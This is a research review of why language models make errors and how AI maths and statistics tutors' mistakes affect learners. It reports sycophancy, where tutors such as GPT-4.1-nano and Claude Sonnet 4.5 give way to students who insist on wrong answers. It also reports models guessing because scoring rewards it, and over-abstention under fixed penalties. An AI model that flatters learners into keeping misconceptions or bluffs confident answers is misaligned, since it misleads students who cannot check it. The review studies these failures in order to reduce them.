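On an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a student loses nothing by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests of language models are scored the same way, so developers who train models to do well on them train them to guess.

Suppose a model has an answer that is 60% likely to be right. If errors cost nothing, giving the answer earns 0.6 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Even an answer with a 1% chance of being right is worth giving. If an error costs three points, the 60% answer earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model does better by admitting that it doesn't know. In general, if p is the chance of being right and c is the cost of an error, answering earns

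p − (1 − p) × c

which is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). At a cost of three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state such a threshold in the instructions for each question. (For a threshold of 75% they print a cost of 2, but their own formula gives 3.)

The researchers looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than it gave a fair answer that contained false statements. OpenAI, where three of the four worked, published a summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three columns below apply different penalties to its figures.

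| Model | No answer | Right | Wrong | Points per 100 questions, errors free | Errors cost 1 | Errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher than the newer model if errors aren't penalized, and much lower if they are. That doesn't prove that scoring rules made o4-mini guess, since the two models differ in many other ways. Vempala, who co-authored the research, described it as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

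Part of the theory concerns errors that arise before any fine-tuning. Kalai and colleagues consider a mixture of half true statements and half plausible false ones, and count the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a cut-off. They prove that the model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice the rate at which it sorts these statements wrongly, by accepting false ones or rejecting true ones. A model that sorts 10% of them wrongly would produce errors at least about 20% of the time. The result assumes that the possible false statements far outnumber the true ones and that the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Sorting mistakes are unavoidable for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

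Algebra follows a pattern, so a model can work out that 3(x − 4) equals 3x − 12 without having seen that expression. The result about birthdays therefore gives little reason to expect lasting errors in a mathematics tutor. The argument about guessing applies better to such a tutor. A tutor that can't tell whether a step is valid could say so and suggest substituting the answer back into the equation. None of the five criteria behind the preference pairs of Petukhova and colleagues rewarded such a reply, and the criterion about showing the student that there was a mistake would probably have counted against it.

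Several groups have since built penalties for errors into training. In *TruthRL* (2025), a right answer earns 1 point, an admission of uncertainty earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, which encourages a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) makes the penalty adjustable and suggests 100 for medical diagnosis and 1 for homework help. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, even if there is a 45% chance that the answer is false. That penalty seems too low for a tutor, because a student doing homework often cannot spot the error.

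A fixed penalty can also make a model too cautious. Early in training, when most of its answers are wrong, abstaining earns more reward than trying to answer. *KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap". The training method compares several replies to the same question, so once all of them are abstentions, they earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. The newest method, in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026), trains a model to meet a stated confidence threshold and largely preserves its general abilities. These methods mostly deal with questions that have one checkable answer, and nobody seems to have tried them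 on a tutor's comments about a student's work.

### Learning the manner before the facts

Fine-tuning examples teach a model how to answer, but they may also contain facts that it doesn't know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured what happens to such facts. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and questions such as "Where is Paris located?". To find out what the model already knew, they collected 170 answers to each question, varying the prompt among ten sets of worked examples. If none was right, they classed the fact as unknown.

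They then fine-tuned the model on sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned few of the unknown facts. After 50 passes it had learned them all but gave more wrong answers to other questions. When every training fact was unknown, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% at the end. On the facts the model had known most firmly before training, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

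A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × k − 8.3 × u

Here k is the share of the whole training set made up of known examples the model has learned so far, and u is the same share for unknown examples. For a set that is half known and half unknown, the formula gives about 41% when the model has learned only the known half, and about 36% when it has learned everything. Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm.

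Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in a small Qwen model. Its accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell to 78% as it learned new facts. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

They traced the damage to interference between similar names. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they replaced the invented names with random codes, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. This counts against the idea that training on unknown facts simply trains a model to make up answers, because the codes were as unknown to the model as the names.

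The damage is also largely avoidable. Mixing old facts back into the training data helps only partly, according to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). Kaplan and colleagues got better results by penalising the model when its probabilities moved away from those of an earlier copy. The model learned the new facts about as well as it did without the penalty, and its accuracy on the old ones fell by only about 2 points. On ordinary instruction data, the penalty reduced the drop in accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7.

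Bluffing may still be a separate problem. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) removed from a set of training answers every claim that the untuned Qwen3-4B couldn't consistently recall. They then trained one model on the original answers and another on the trimmed ones, and asked both for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the first model's claims and 56.2% of the second's. The second model was more reliable mostly because it said less. It refused to write 252 of the biographies, compared with 4 for the first model, and made 2,561 supported claims in total, compared with 5,061.

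None of these experiments involved a tutor, and they apply only loosely to mathematics tutoring, where a reply about the price of 43 brownies needs only the facts in the problem. Petukhova and colleagues also ran the imitation stage for at most five passes, with early stopping, so their results are unlikely to be explained by the heavy losses that Gekhman and colleagues saw after 50 passes. The explanation is more plausible for definitions, such as the difference between a nominal and an ordinal variable.

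A small model trained to imitate GPT-5's comments on students' mistakes may likewise learn to name a mistake confidently without learning to find it. Jia, Cui and colleagues report results consistent with this for older feedback systems in *On Assessing the Faithfulness of LLM-generated Feedback on Student Assignments*. They fine-tuned BART, a small language model, on 434 programming project reports and the instructor's comments on them. In BART's feedback on new reports, 27.1% of the content was unfaithful to the student's report, compared with 23.5% for prompted GPT-4.

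The fine-tuned model, BART, more often contradicted the student's report. For example, it said a test plan was missing when the student had supplied one. The instructor did criticise test plans, so the model may have learned to make this criticism without learning to check whether it applied. GPT-4 more often added claims that the report neither supported nor contradicted, such as a remark about screenshots that weren't there. BART is much smaller than GPT-4, so the comparison can't show whether fine-tuning itself made the feedback less accurate.

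### Learning the students' mistakes

A developer might train a model on tutoring transcripts, which contain students' errors as well as tutors' explanations, so that it can predict what a student will get wrong. In *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model*, Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2024) measured the side effects of this training on Vicuna, an open model from 2023. They trained it on 648 biology tutoring conversations to write the student's next turn, then tested it on general benchmarks. As a control, they trained another copy to write the tutor's turns.

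| Vicuna 7B | TruthfulQA | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 50.3% | 53.2% | 51.0% |
| Trained on tutors' turns | 52.3% | 52.1% | 51.3% |
| Trained on students' turns | 36.9% | 40.6% | 50.8% |
| Trained on marked students' turns | 44.8% | 45.5% | 51.5% |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common false beliefs, ARC has grade-school science questions, and MMLU covers 57 school, university and professional subjects. Training on students' turns lowered the model's scores by about 13 percentage points on each of the first two tests but by almost nothing on MMLU, so the model probably hadn't suffered a general loss of knowledge. It may have learned to answer as a mistaken student would, which TruthfulQA is well suited to detect.

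The remedy was to put a special marker before and after every student turn in the training data, to signal when the model should imitate a student. This recovered 59% of the performance lost on TruthfulQA and 39% of that lost on ARC. In the larger 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, it recovered only 47% and 20%.

*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, suggests that the mix of examples matters more than the presence of mistakes. The researchers wrote a program that generates linear equations with correct or deliberately flawed solutions, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, which turns 3(x − 4) into 3x − 4. They first trained three small models to solve the equations correctly, then trained them on a single flaw. The models began to make errors even on types of equation where the flaw couldn't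 apply. Adding one correct example for every four flawed ones removed most of these errors.

When the researchers trained the models on ten flaws at once, the models learned to reproduce all of them on request, and their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from 93% to 98%. The researchers suspect that seeing many kinds of mistake helped the models tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The training needed hundreds of examples of each flaw, with the steps written out. With only 80 of each, the models learned just one of the ten reliably, and a single class would rarely supply even that many. The study tested whether the models could solve equations and reproduce flaws, so it doesn't show that they could recognise a flaw in a real student's work.

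The third explanation, that models pick up errors from students' mistakes, has been tested on educational data, but it applies only to models that learn to write as students. Petukhova and colleagues trained their models to write only tutors' turns. In the Vicuna experiment, the model trained on tutors' turns did not lose accuracy overall. Learning from students' mistakes therefore probably did not cause the errors in Qwen3-8B's replies.

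### Agreeing with a wrong answer

Developers also train models on people's judgements of which reply is better. If people prefer replies that agree with them, a model may learn to agree even when they are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic tutor would tend to accept students' wrong steps as correct.

Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, measured how much a student's suggestion changes a model's answer. He tested five OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 on MMLU's 14,042 multiple-choice questions, first without a suggestion and then with a short opening such as "Is it distance decay?". The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, was right 68% of the time without a suggestion. Its accuracy fell by up to 15 points when the student mentioned a wrong answer and rose by up to 14.7 points when the student mentioned the right one. A student who mentioned a wrong answer, and so needed more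 help, could therefore be almost 30 points less likely to get a correct response than a student who mentioned the right one.

The larger models were less likely to switch to an answer that the student had mentioned. Across right and wrong suggestions, GPT-4o switched on 4.4% of questions, GPT-4.1 on 6.2% and GPT-4.1-nano on 18.8%. GPT-4.1 switched more often than GPT-4o, although it was newer and generally more capable. In one example, GPT-4.1-nano gave the correct option a probability of 63.7%. When the student asked about a wrong option instead, the correct option's probability fell to 1% and the wrong option's rose to 98.9%.

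These models had to reply with a single letter, with no tutoring prompt and no room to reason. A conversation gives a tutor more chance to explain why an answer is wrong, but it also gives the student more chance to insist. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) presents a test of such insistence, using 360 misconceptions from six subjects, including mathematics, physics and computer science. In each short dialogue, the student pushes back in one of three ways: appealing to authority ("my notes say I'm right"), asking the tutor to spare their feelings, or defending the mistake with advanced terms from another context, such as relativity in a beginner's question about motion. Each kind of pushback is used at three levels of confidence, which makes 3,240 dialogues in total.

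A tutor fails if it accepts the misconception, or substantially blurs the correction, after the student pushes back. Both models in the study sometimes did so. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 held up better against out-of-place jargon than against appeals to authority or feelings, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave way to the jargon. A developer who tested only one kind of pressure could easily miss failures under the others. Kasneci and Kasneci don't present their results as an estimate of how often tutors in general give way. Scoring is difficult because a gentle correction and a polite concession can look similar. The researchers treat disagreement between their two automatic judges as a sign that a verdict is unreliable.

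Both studies show that models change their answers under social pressure, but neither compares a model before and after training on human approval, so they can't identify the cause. A model could also learn from ordinary text that a suggested answer is often right. General research gives some support to the approval explanation. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and how the reward models used in training inherit that preference. But Kalai and colleagues cite work in which training on human preferences made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The effect of such training probably depends more on what raters reward than on the use of human raters.

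Newer models can also resist considerable pressure, as the best ones did in the truss benchmark when a student insisted that correct work was wrong.

### What checkable answers have changed

All four explanations describe pressures towards error, but a different kind of training can counter them. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a program rewards the model only when its answer matches a known one, so a fluent but wrong solution gets no reward. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained partly in this way, writes out long working before it answers. Kalai and colleagues compared it with DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. When asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. R1 spelled out the word letter by letter and reliably reached the correct answer, 1.

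That is a toy problem, and the working itself may account for much of the improvement. But newer models have also made large gains in subjects that tutors teach, such as formal proofs, where Gemini 2.5 Pro far outscored GPT-4.1. Errors of this kind are clearly not permanent. OpenAI also rejects the idea that false statements are inevitable, arguing that a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

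Much of what a tutor writes can't be checked against an answer key. A program can confirm that x = 17, but it can't easily confirm that a student went wrong because they confused equations with inequalities. Training on final answers may improve such diagnoses indirectly, by making the model better at the underlying mathematics. It is uncertain whether this works reliably, because a model's ability to solve a problem was among the weakest predictors of whether it could find the first error in a student's solution.

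### Training for teaching and correctness together

Measured results suggest that training can improve a tutor's teaching manner with little loss of accuracy. SocraticLM regained nearly all of its lost problem-solving accuracy once its training included ordinary worked problems, and TutorRL-7B lost almost none.

In the Vicuna experiment, training on tutors' turns raised the average score across seven benchmarks slightly, from 60.8% to 61.0%. But when the tutor-trained model wrote its own answers to the TruthfulQA questions, one of the scores that compare its wording with reference answers fell from 51.4 to 47.1. Sonkar and colleagues concentrate on the multiple-choice results, where this model, their control, held steady, but writing answers is closer to what a tutor does. The lower score may reflect a change of style as much as a loss of accuracy, because a true answer can score poorly if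 its wording differs from the reference answers.

Petukhova and colleagues used one set of preference pairs to train models for both teaching quality and factual accuracy, and the balance between the two was unstable. When the smaller Qwen3-4B received only the dialogue, preference optimisation lowered its factuality rate from 43.1% to 32.9%. The rate fell from 60.7% to 40.5% in replies to students who were right and rose slightly, from 24.0% to 24.6%, in replies to students who were wrong. When the model also received the flag showing whether the student was correct, the overall rate rose from 56.1% to 58.3%.

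Qwen3-8B showed nearly the opposite pattern, gaining 2 points without the flag and losing 16 with it, so the flag may not reliably protect a model from learning to find fault everywhere. The researchers also trained on all five criteria at once, so their results can't show how much the four criteria other than factuality reduced accuracy, if at all. Training the same model with and without the pairs for each criterion would help to measure that effect.

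The tension between teaching and correctness may come partly from people's goals as well as from the training method. Kasneci and Kasneci discuss the objection that blunt correction can discourage a learner, so a tutor may reasonably soften its reply. They accept tact and hedging, but not a reply that leaves the student believing the misconception. A preference pair could reflect that distinction by favoring a kind reply that corrects the mistake over an equally kind one that accepts it, so that training would not reward agreement as a form of politeness.

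## What learners noticed when a statistics chatbot gave wrong answers

Learners who notice a tutor's mistake can disregard it or look up the right answer, so the harm depends partly on how often they notice. Li, Song and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, using a statistics chatbot they had programmed to make some errors.

### A chatbot with planted errors

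The 177 college students and adult learners in the study learned introductory statistics in a setting that resembled an online course. They worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot for help whenever they liked. For each topic, the researchers designed a specific false statement for the chatbot to make.

Participants could consult an online textbook and search the web at any time. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and a small cash bonus encouraged participants to use it, so they had more reason to check the answers than most students have at home.

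Participants had only about a 15% chance of correctly reporting an error, according to the university's own account of the research, Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). It also reports that participants who encountered errors averaged 25% to 30% on the practice problems, while a control group whose chatbot made no errors averaged 60% to 66%.

Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors lowered learners' self-efficacy, their belief that they can succeed at a task. A learner who carefully applies a wrong formula from the chatbot and gets the problem wrong may well conclude that they are bad at statistics.

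### Errors encountered and errors reported

Suppose a student reads 400 tutor replies over a course, and 5% of them contain an error, close to the 5.5% implied by the older algebra dialogues. The student encounters 20 errors. With a 15% chance of reporting each one, the student reports about 3 and leaves 17 unreported.

The result depends heavily on the error rate. Human tutors in the LearnLM trial found about one error in every 720 drafts. At that rate, most students would read 400 replies without encountering an error.

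Some errors are also much easier to notice than others. One faulty draft to a pupil in that trial, reproduced in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, read, "So you're saying the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2?" The human tutor changed the 2 to a 3, presumably because the pupil had said 3. The pupil could have caught that mistake without knowing any mathematics, by remembering their own answer.

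A low reporting rate is less of a problem for a developer than for a student. If ten students see the same error and each independently has a 15% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. The developer could then correct the error for later students. But a language model's replies are worded differently each time, so many errors may appear only once.

### Why learners missed the errors

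In surveys and interviews, some participants said they compared the chatbot's replies with what they already knew and saw no need to check further unless the two conflicted. Li told Stevens News that this may not work for people whose prior knowledge is limited or wrong.

Suppose a chatbot tells three learners that the median of 2, 3 and 10 is 5. The median is the middle value, 3, and the chatbot has given the mean. A learner who knows the definition sees the error. A learner who has never heard of a median knows nothing that contradicts the reply. A learner who confuses the median with the mean works out (2 + 3 + 10)/3 = 5 and takes the reply as confirmation.

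In a power engineering course described in *VArsity* (2025), students had to find the mistakes in a solution by ChatGPT. One student worked through the problem without looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer, and didn't know what to do next.

Comparing a chatbot's reply with prior knowledge seems very common. All 21 upper-secondary students interviewed for *From initial trust to critical reconstruction* said they did it. One had memorised photosynthesis from a textbook and so noticed that a chatbot had swapped its two stages. Students who were still unsure after this comparison sometimes consulted outside sources, especially when a lot depended on the answer.

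Other participants in the statistics study assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, particularly when the topic was new to them. Li thinks its eloquent, confident wording encouraged this trust. Participants who trusted the chatbot less correctly reported its errors more often. Distrust may not be the reason, since people who know more statistics may both trust a chatbot less and find its mistakes more easily. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later test of remedies, also mentions mental overload and a preference for short-term gains as reasons that learners miss errors.

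Students also tend to ask for help with the topics on which they are least able to judge the reply. *AI in the Classroom*, an observation of students at a UK medical school, reports that they used ChatGPT mainly when they were stuck and rarely compared its answers with other sources. In one session, ChatGPT wrongly stated that protamine, a drug that counteracts the blood thinner heparin, binds reversibly. The statement was plausible, and the students noticed the mistake only because a lecture had covered the correct mechanism.

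*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports a similar pattern among computer engineering students, who most often noticed errors in coding and other technical topics. Invented references were also fairly easy to catch because students could look them up, but students tended to miss flawed reasoning. This evidence is weaker because students can only describe the errors they noticed, and computer engineers probably ask more questions about code than about anything else.

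### Who reported less and who lost more

Non-native English speakers and participants with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. Practice scores fell more among women and among participants who knew less about the subject beforehand. The groups that reported fewer errors were not necessarily the ones whose scores fell most.

A non-native speaker might notice that a reply looks odd but assume they misread it, or might hesitate to report an error without being sure. Either way, they could distrust the reply and still solve the problem correctly, so a low reporting rate doesn't necessarily mean that the errors did much harm.

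The larger drop among people with little prior knowledge makes sense, because someone who already knows how to find a median can solve the problem without the chatbot, so a wrong reply harms them less. The larger drop among women has no equally obvious explanation. Stevens News does not give the size of any group or of its drop, so it is hard to tell how large or how certain these differences are.

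### How reporting and practice scores can mislead

Participants probably noticed more than 15% of the errors, because someone can see a mistake, ignore the reply and continue with the problem without clicking the button. The practice scores give a rough idea of how much higher the true share could be.

Suppose that a share *m* of participants believed the error and got the problem wrong as a result, while everyone else did as well as the control group. Accuracy among participants who encountered errors would then be

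accuracy with errors = (1 − *m*) × accuracy without errors

The midpoints of the published ranges give 27.5 = (1 − *m*) × 63, so *m*, the share of participants who were misled, is about 56%. It would be higher if some people who believed the error still got the problem right. On these assumptions, at most about 44% of participants were not misled, and some of those may not have noticed anything because they didn't rely on the reply. The share who noticed could therefore be well above 15% but was probably below half. That upper limit would be higher if people who noticed an error did worse than the control group, for instance because checking used up their time.

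The size of the drop in scores also depends on which errors the researchers chose. Each error concerned the topic that the participant was practising, so a participant who believed it was likely to get the next problem wrong. Many errors that chatbots make on their own have less effect. When GPT-4 did not accept 0.3021 euros for 30 cents in the statistics exam, the mistake did not affect anything students would need for another task. The gap of 30 points or more therefore shows how much a relevant error can lower scores, and the average error would probably lower them less.

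The study was also quasi-experimental, meaning that the groups it compared were not formed purely at random. Participants used the chatbot freely, so those who were struggling may have asked more questions and encountered more errors. Some of the gap would then reflect their existing difficulties rather than the effect of the errors. The researchers used Bayesian causal inference, a family of statistical methods for estimating effects, to adjust for such differences between participants, but it can account only for those they measured or modelled. A gap this large is unlikely to come entirely from such differences, though its exact size is less certain.

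The published scores measure how participants performed in practice while they could still use the faulty chatbot. A participant who copied a wrong formula into an answer may have forgotten it by the next day, or may have remembered it for the exam. A lower practice score is therefore weak evidence of lasting harm, although Li and colleagues describe the effect as harm to learning outcomes. Pardos (2025) summarises a trial that examined learning gain directly by comparing faulty feedback from a language model with no feedback.

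### Children and a robot maths tutor

Primary-school children were much better at spotting errors in a University of Hertfordshire study, *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*. In 2023, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues took Pepper, a humanoid robot, into a local school. The robot read out GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to questions from the Year 3 mathematics curriculum, for ages 7 and 8. The model had made some kind of mistake on 13 of the 29 questions.

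The 77 children, from Years 3 to 5, each saw 20 questions. For each one, they wrote down their own answer, heard and read the robot's, and then rated it on a scale of five faces. About half of the robot's answers contained a mistake. After each mistake, the robot apologised and gave the correct answer, and a researcher discussed it with the class.

The children rated 332 of 460 wrong answers as wrong, or 72%. Choosing a face at random would have given about 40%, because two of the five faces meant "wrong". The children were better at spotting errors when they had solved the problem themselves. The counts in the paper's charts also show how often they rejected answers that were right or partly right:

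| Robot's answer | Rated wrong by children who had the right answer | Rated wrong by children who had a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 176 of 217 (81%) | 156 of 243 (64%) |
| Partly right | 32 of 177 (18%) | 71 of 120 (59%) |
| Right | 22 of 533 (4%) | 108 of 248 (44%) |

The children seem to have done what the statistics learners described, comparing the robot's answer with their own and rejecting it if the two differed. This works well when the child's own answer is right. Children who had a wrong answer rejected 64% of the robot's wrong answers but also 44% of its right ones, so much of their apparent success at spotting errors was disagreement with the robot.

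The partly right answers are the most worrying in a tutor. On four of the five questions in this group, the chatbot gave a correct answer with a wrong explanation. Children who had solved the problem rejected only 18% of these replies, probably because the final answer matched their own. Some may have thought they were supposed to rate only the answer. But a child who checks only a tutor's final answer will miss wrong steps that lead to a right answer, which were common in the algebra dialogues.

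Older children did no better than younger ones, although the questions should have been easier for them. Helal and colleagues report a significant difference between girls' and boys' ratings overall, but the two groups rejected wrong answers at nearly the same rate, 72% for girls and 73% for boys. Girls accepted only 10% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for boys, and were more often undecided. These results give no sign that girls are more easily misled, though the study measured ratings and not later loss in performance.

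The 72% and the 15% measure different things. The children had already worked out their own answers, had to judge each of the robot's, and soon learned that it was often wrong. They also sat in groups, so some may have followed a classmate's opinion. The statistics learners had to suspect an error without being prompted and then take an extra step to report it. Many of them had turned to the chatbot because they did not have an answer.

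### When students know they are looking for errors

Engineering students also recognized most wrong answers when researchers asked them directly about each one. Deutsch and Oca showed 38 students at Duke University four solutions by GPT-5.1 to multiple-choice physics questions, each with a short explanation, and asked whether each was correct. Two were wrong. Of the 38 students, 36 rejected one of these and 34 rejected the other, a combined rate of 92%.

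Students were worse at recognising correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones. They rejected correct solutions in 16 of 76 cases (21%). The paper states the opposite at one point, but its counts support this comparison. Students who expect a trick may find fault with correct work.

This matters more when most replies are correct, as they are with a good tutor. If a student judged 400 replies at these rates and 20 were wrong, the student would reject about 18 of the 20 errors but also about 80 of the 380 correct replies, so about four out of five rejections would be mistakes. The student would still catch far more errors than the 3 in the earlier example. Students who knew that errors were rare would probably reject fewer replies of both kinds.

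Students who used AI more frequently tended to make fewer correct judgements (correlation −0.36). Students who were more confident that they could detect AI errors also tended to do worse, but this correlation (−0.30) was not statistically significant. Regular use might make people less careful, or weaker students might use AI more. The correlations also don't show that frequent users missed more errors, because the score combined all four solutions, and 16 of the 22 wrong judgements were rejections of correct work.

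Locating the errors in a solution is harder than judging whether the solution is right. The power engineering students in *VArsity* examined a solution by OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, that contained three errors. Although the students were taking a course in the subject and knew they were supposed to look for mistakes, 7 of the 30 found none, 7 found one, 5 found two and 11 found all three. Together they found 50 of a possible 90, or 56%.

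Students accept many more wrong answers without any such instruction. In an experiment reported in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students with open access to ChatGPT accepted 62.4% of its incorrect recommendations. When the task included a reflection step, the figure fell to 39.7%, and students still often followed correct ones.

### Prior knowledge and convincing explanations

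In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement over having no explanation. Students who had read misleading explanations were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so they could not have relied on their own doubts to decide which answers to check. Random assignment makes this trial stronger evidence of cause and effect than the statistics study, though the students were making diagnoses, not following a course with a tutor.

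*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes an experiment that compared people with different amounts of medical knowledge. A language model's explanations improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing rationale for bad advice, and people with more clinical experience were more resistant to such advice.

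If the figures for laypeople applied to every case, explanations would help them on average as long as the AI was wrong less than about 38% of the time, since 0.62 × 13 roughly equals 0.38 × 21. Most current tutors are wrong much less often than that. But Teng and colleagues found no clear benefit from correct explanations for their students, and without a benefit even rare errors would leave students worse off. Whether an imperfect tutor is worth using therefore depends as much on how much its correct replies help students as on how often it is wrong.

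Li suggests keeping chatbots away from students who are first learning a concept and introducing them later, such as when students are preparing for a test. This fits the evidence on prior knowledge, but it withholds help from the students who may need it most. It also makes less sense for a tutor that errs once in 700 replies than for one that errs once in 20.

A beginner can sometimes judge an explanation without knowing the subject. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with an AI that was sometimes wrong. People recovered from 27.5% of the AI's errors when they saw only its answer, and from 47.5% when they also saw an explanation by a language model. With the explanation, they also agreed with more of the AI's correct answers. LSAT questions test reasoning about a supplied text,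 so people can check each claim in the explanation against it. Someone learning what a median is has no such text to check a reply against unless they open the textbook.

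## A trial in which learners improved despite wrong feedback

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, found that learners improved more with feedback that always contained an error than with no feedback. This seems to contradict the statistics study by Li and colleagues, in which a chatbot's errors were associated with much lower practice scores.

### Four groups and twelve problems

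The 252 learners worked on twelve mathematics problems covering three learning objectives, on an open-source tutoring platform. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups got feedback from a language model, with errors in none, half or all of the texts, and the fourth got no feedback. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to search the results for a comparison that happens to look good.

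Each lesson had two test questions, which learners answered before and after the lesson. If each learning objective had its own lesson, a learner's score was based on six questions, so one more right answer raised the score by almost 17 percentage points.

| Group | Significant gain between the tests | Gain compared with no feedback | Time and confusion compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
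| Error-free (0% of texts) | Yes | Higher | No significant difference reported |
| Mixed (50%) | None reported | No significant difference reported | No significant difference reported |
| All-errors (100%) | Yes | Higher | Both higher |

The published abstract lists the significant differences but gives no averages or effect sizes. With about 63 learners in each group, a difference between two groups has to reach about 0.35 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level, so both successful groups probably beat the no-feedback group by at least that much. Small trials tend to overstate the effects that reach significance.

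The abstract contradicts itself about how useful learners found the feedback. According to one sentence, the all-errors group rated its feedback as more useful than the other two feedback groups rated theirs, but according to a later one, perceived usefulness "declined with more hallucinations". The later sentence is more likely to be correct, because it fits the accuracy ratings, which fell as errors increased, and because the researchers use it to conclude that learners' impressions are a poor guide to how much feedback teaches them. This is only a guess, so the usefulness result can't support an argument either way.

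### Whether learners noticed the errors and thought harder

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners in the all-errors group noticed inaccuracies, spent longer on the feedback and perhaps thought about it more deeply. For example, a learner who reads that 3(x − 4) equals 3x − 4 might doubt it and try x = 5. The first expression gives 3 and the second gives 11, so they aren't equal, and the learner may go on to work out why. A learner who read the correct rule might have accepted it without checking.

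The group's results fit this account. Its members rated their feedback as less accurate, took more time than the no-feedback group and were more confused. But these are group averages, so they don't show that the learners who noticed errors were the ones who improved. The averages could look the same if, for example, 40 people learned from the correct parts of the feedback while 20 others spotted the errors, became confused and learned nothing.

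The extra time is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison group had no feedback to read. A comparison with the error-free group would be more informative, but the abstract doesn't report that the all-errors group took significantly longer than that group.

Learners who knew more beforehand were better at recognising wrong feedback as inaccurate. If recognising errors produced the learning, these learners should have gained the most from wrong feedback, but prior knowledge made no significant difference to the effect of feedback on learning gain. This is some evidence against that explanation, but it isn't decisive, because a learner who gets five of six questions right on the first test can improve by only one, and a trial of this size could easily miss a difference between subgroups.

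### What a faulty explanation can still teach

A simpler possibility is that the faulty feedback was mostly right. Suppose a tutor solving 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 multiplies out the bracket correctly, subtracts 2x from both sides to get x − 12 = 5, and then concludes that x = 18 instead of 17. A learner who had no idea how to begin has still seen the whole method, and may use it on the next equation and get the addition right.

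In the first experiment of *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), 1,200 participants practised high-school-level problems. Some saw only the correct answer, and others also saw a language model's explanation of it. Everyone then took a test with new questions and no help. Participants who had seen explanations scored higher than those who had seen only answers, especially if they had tried the problems before reading the explanations.

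Kumar and colleagues also analysed how participants solved the test problems, and they attribute the improvement to people adopting the strategies they had seen. In one problem with an unspecified quantity, a version of GPT-4 instructed to act like a human tutor suggested choosing a value for that quantity to make the problem easier. A learner can copy that strategy even if the tutor then makes an arithmetic mistake.

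The second experiment included explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who read these gained more than people who saw only the correct answer, but less than people who read correct explanations. This makes sense if learners picked up the method from a faulty explanation but learned less because of the error, whether or not they noticed it.

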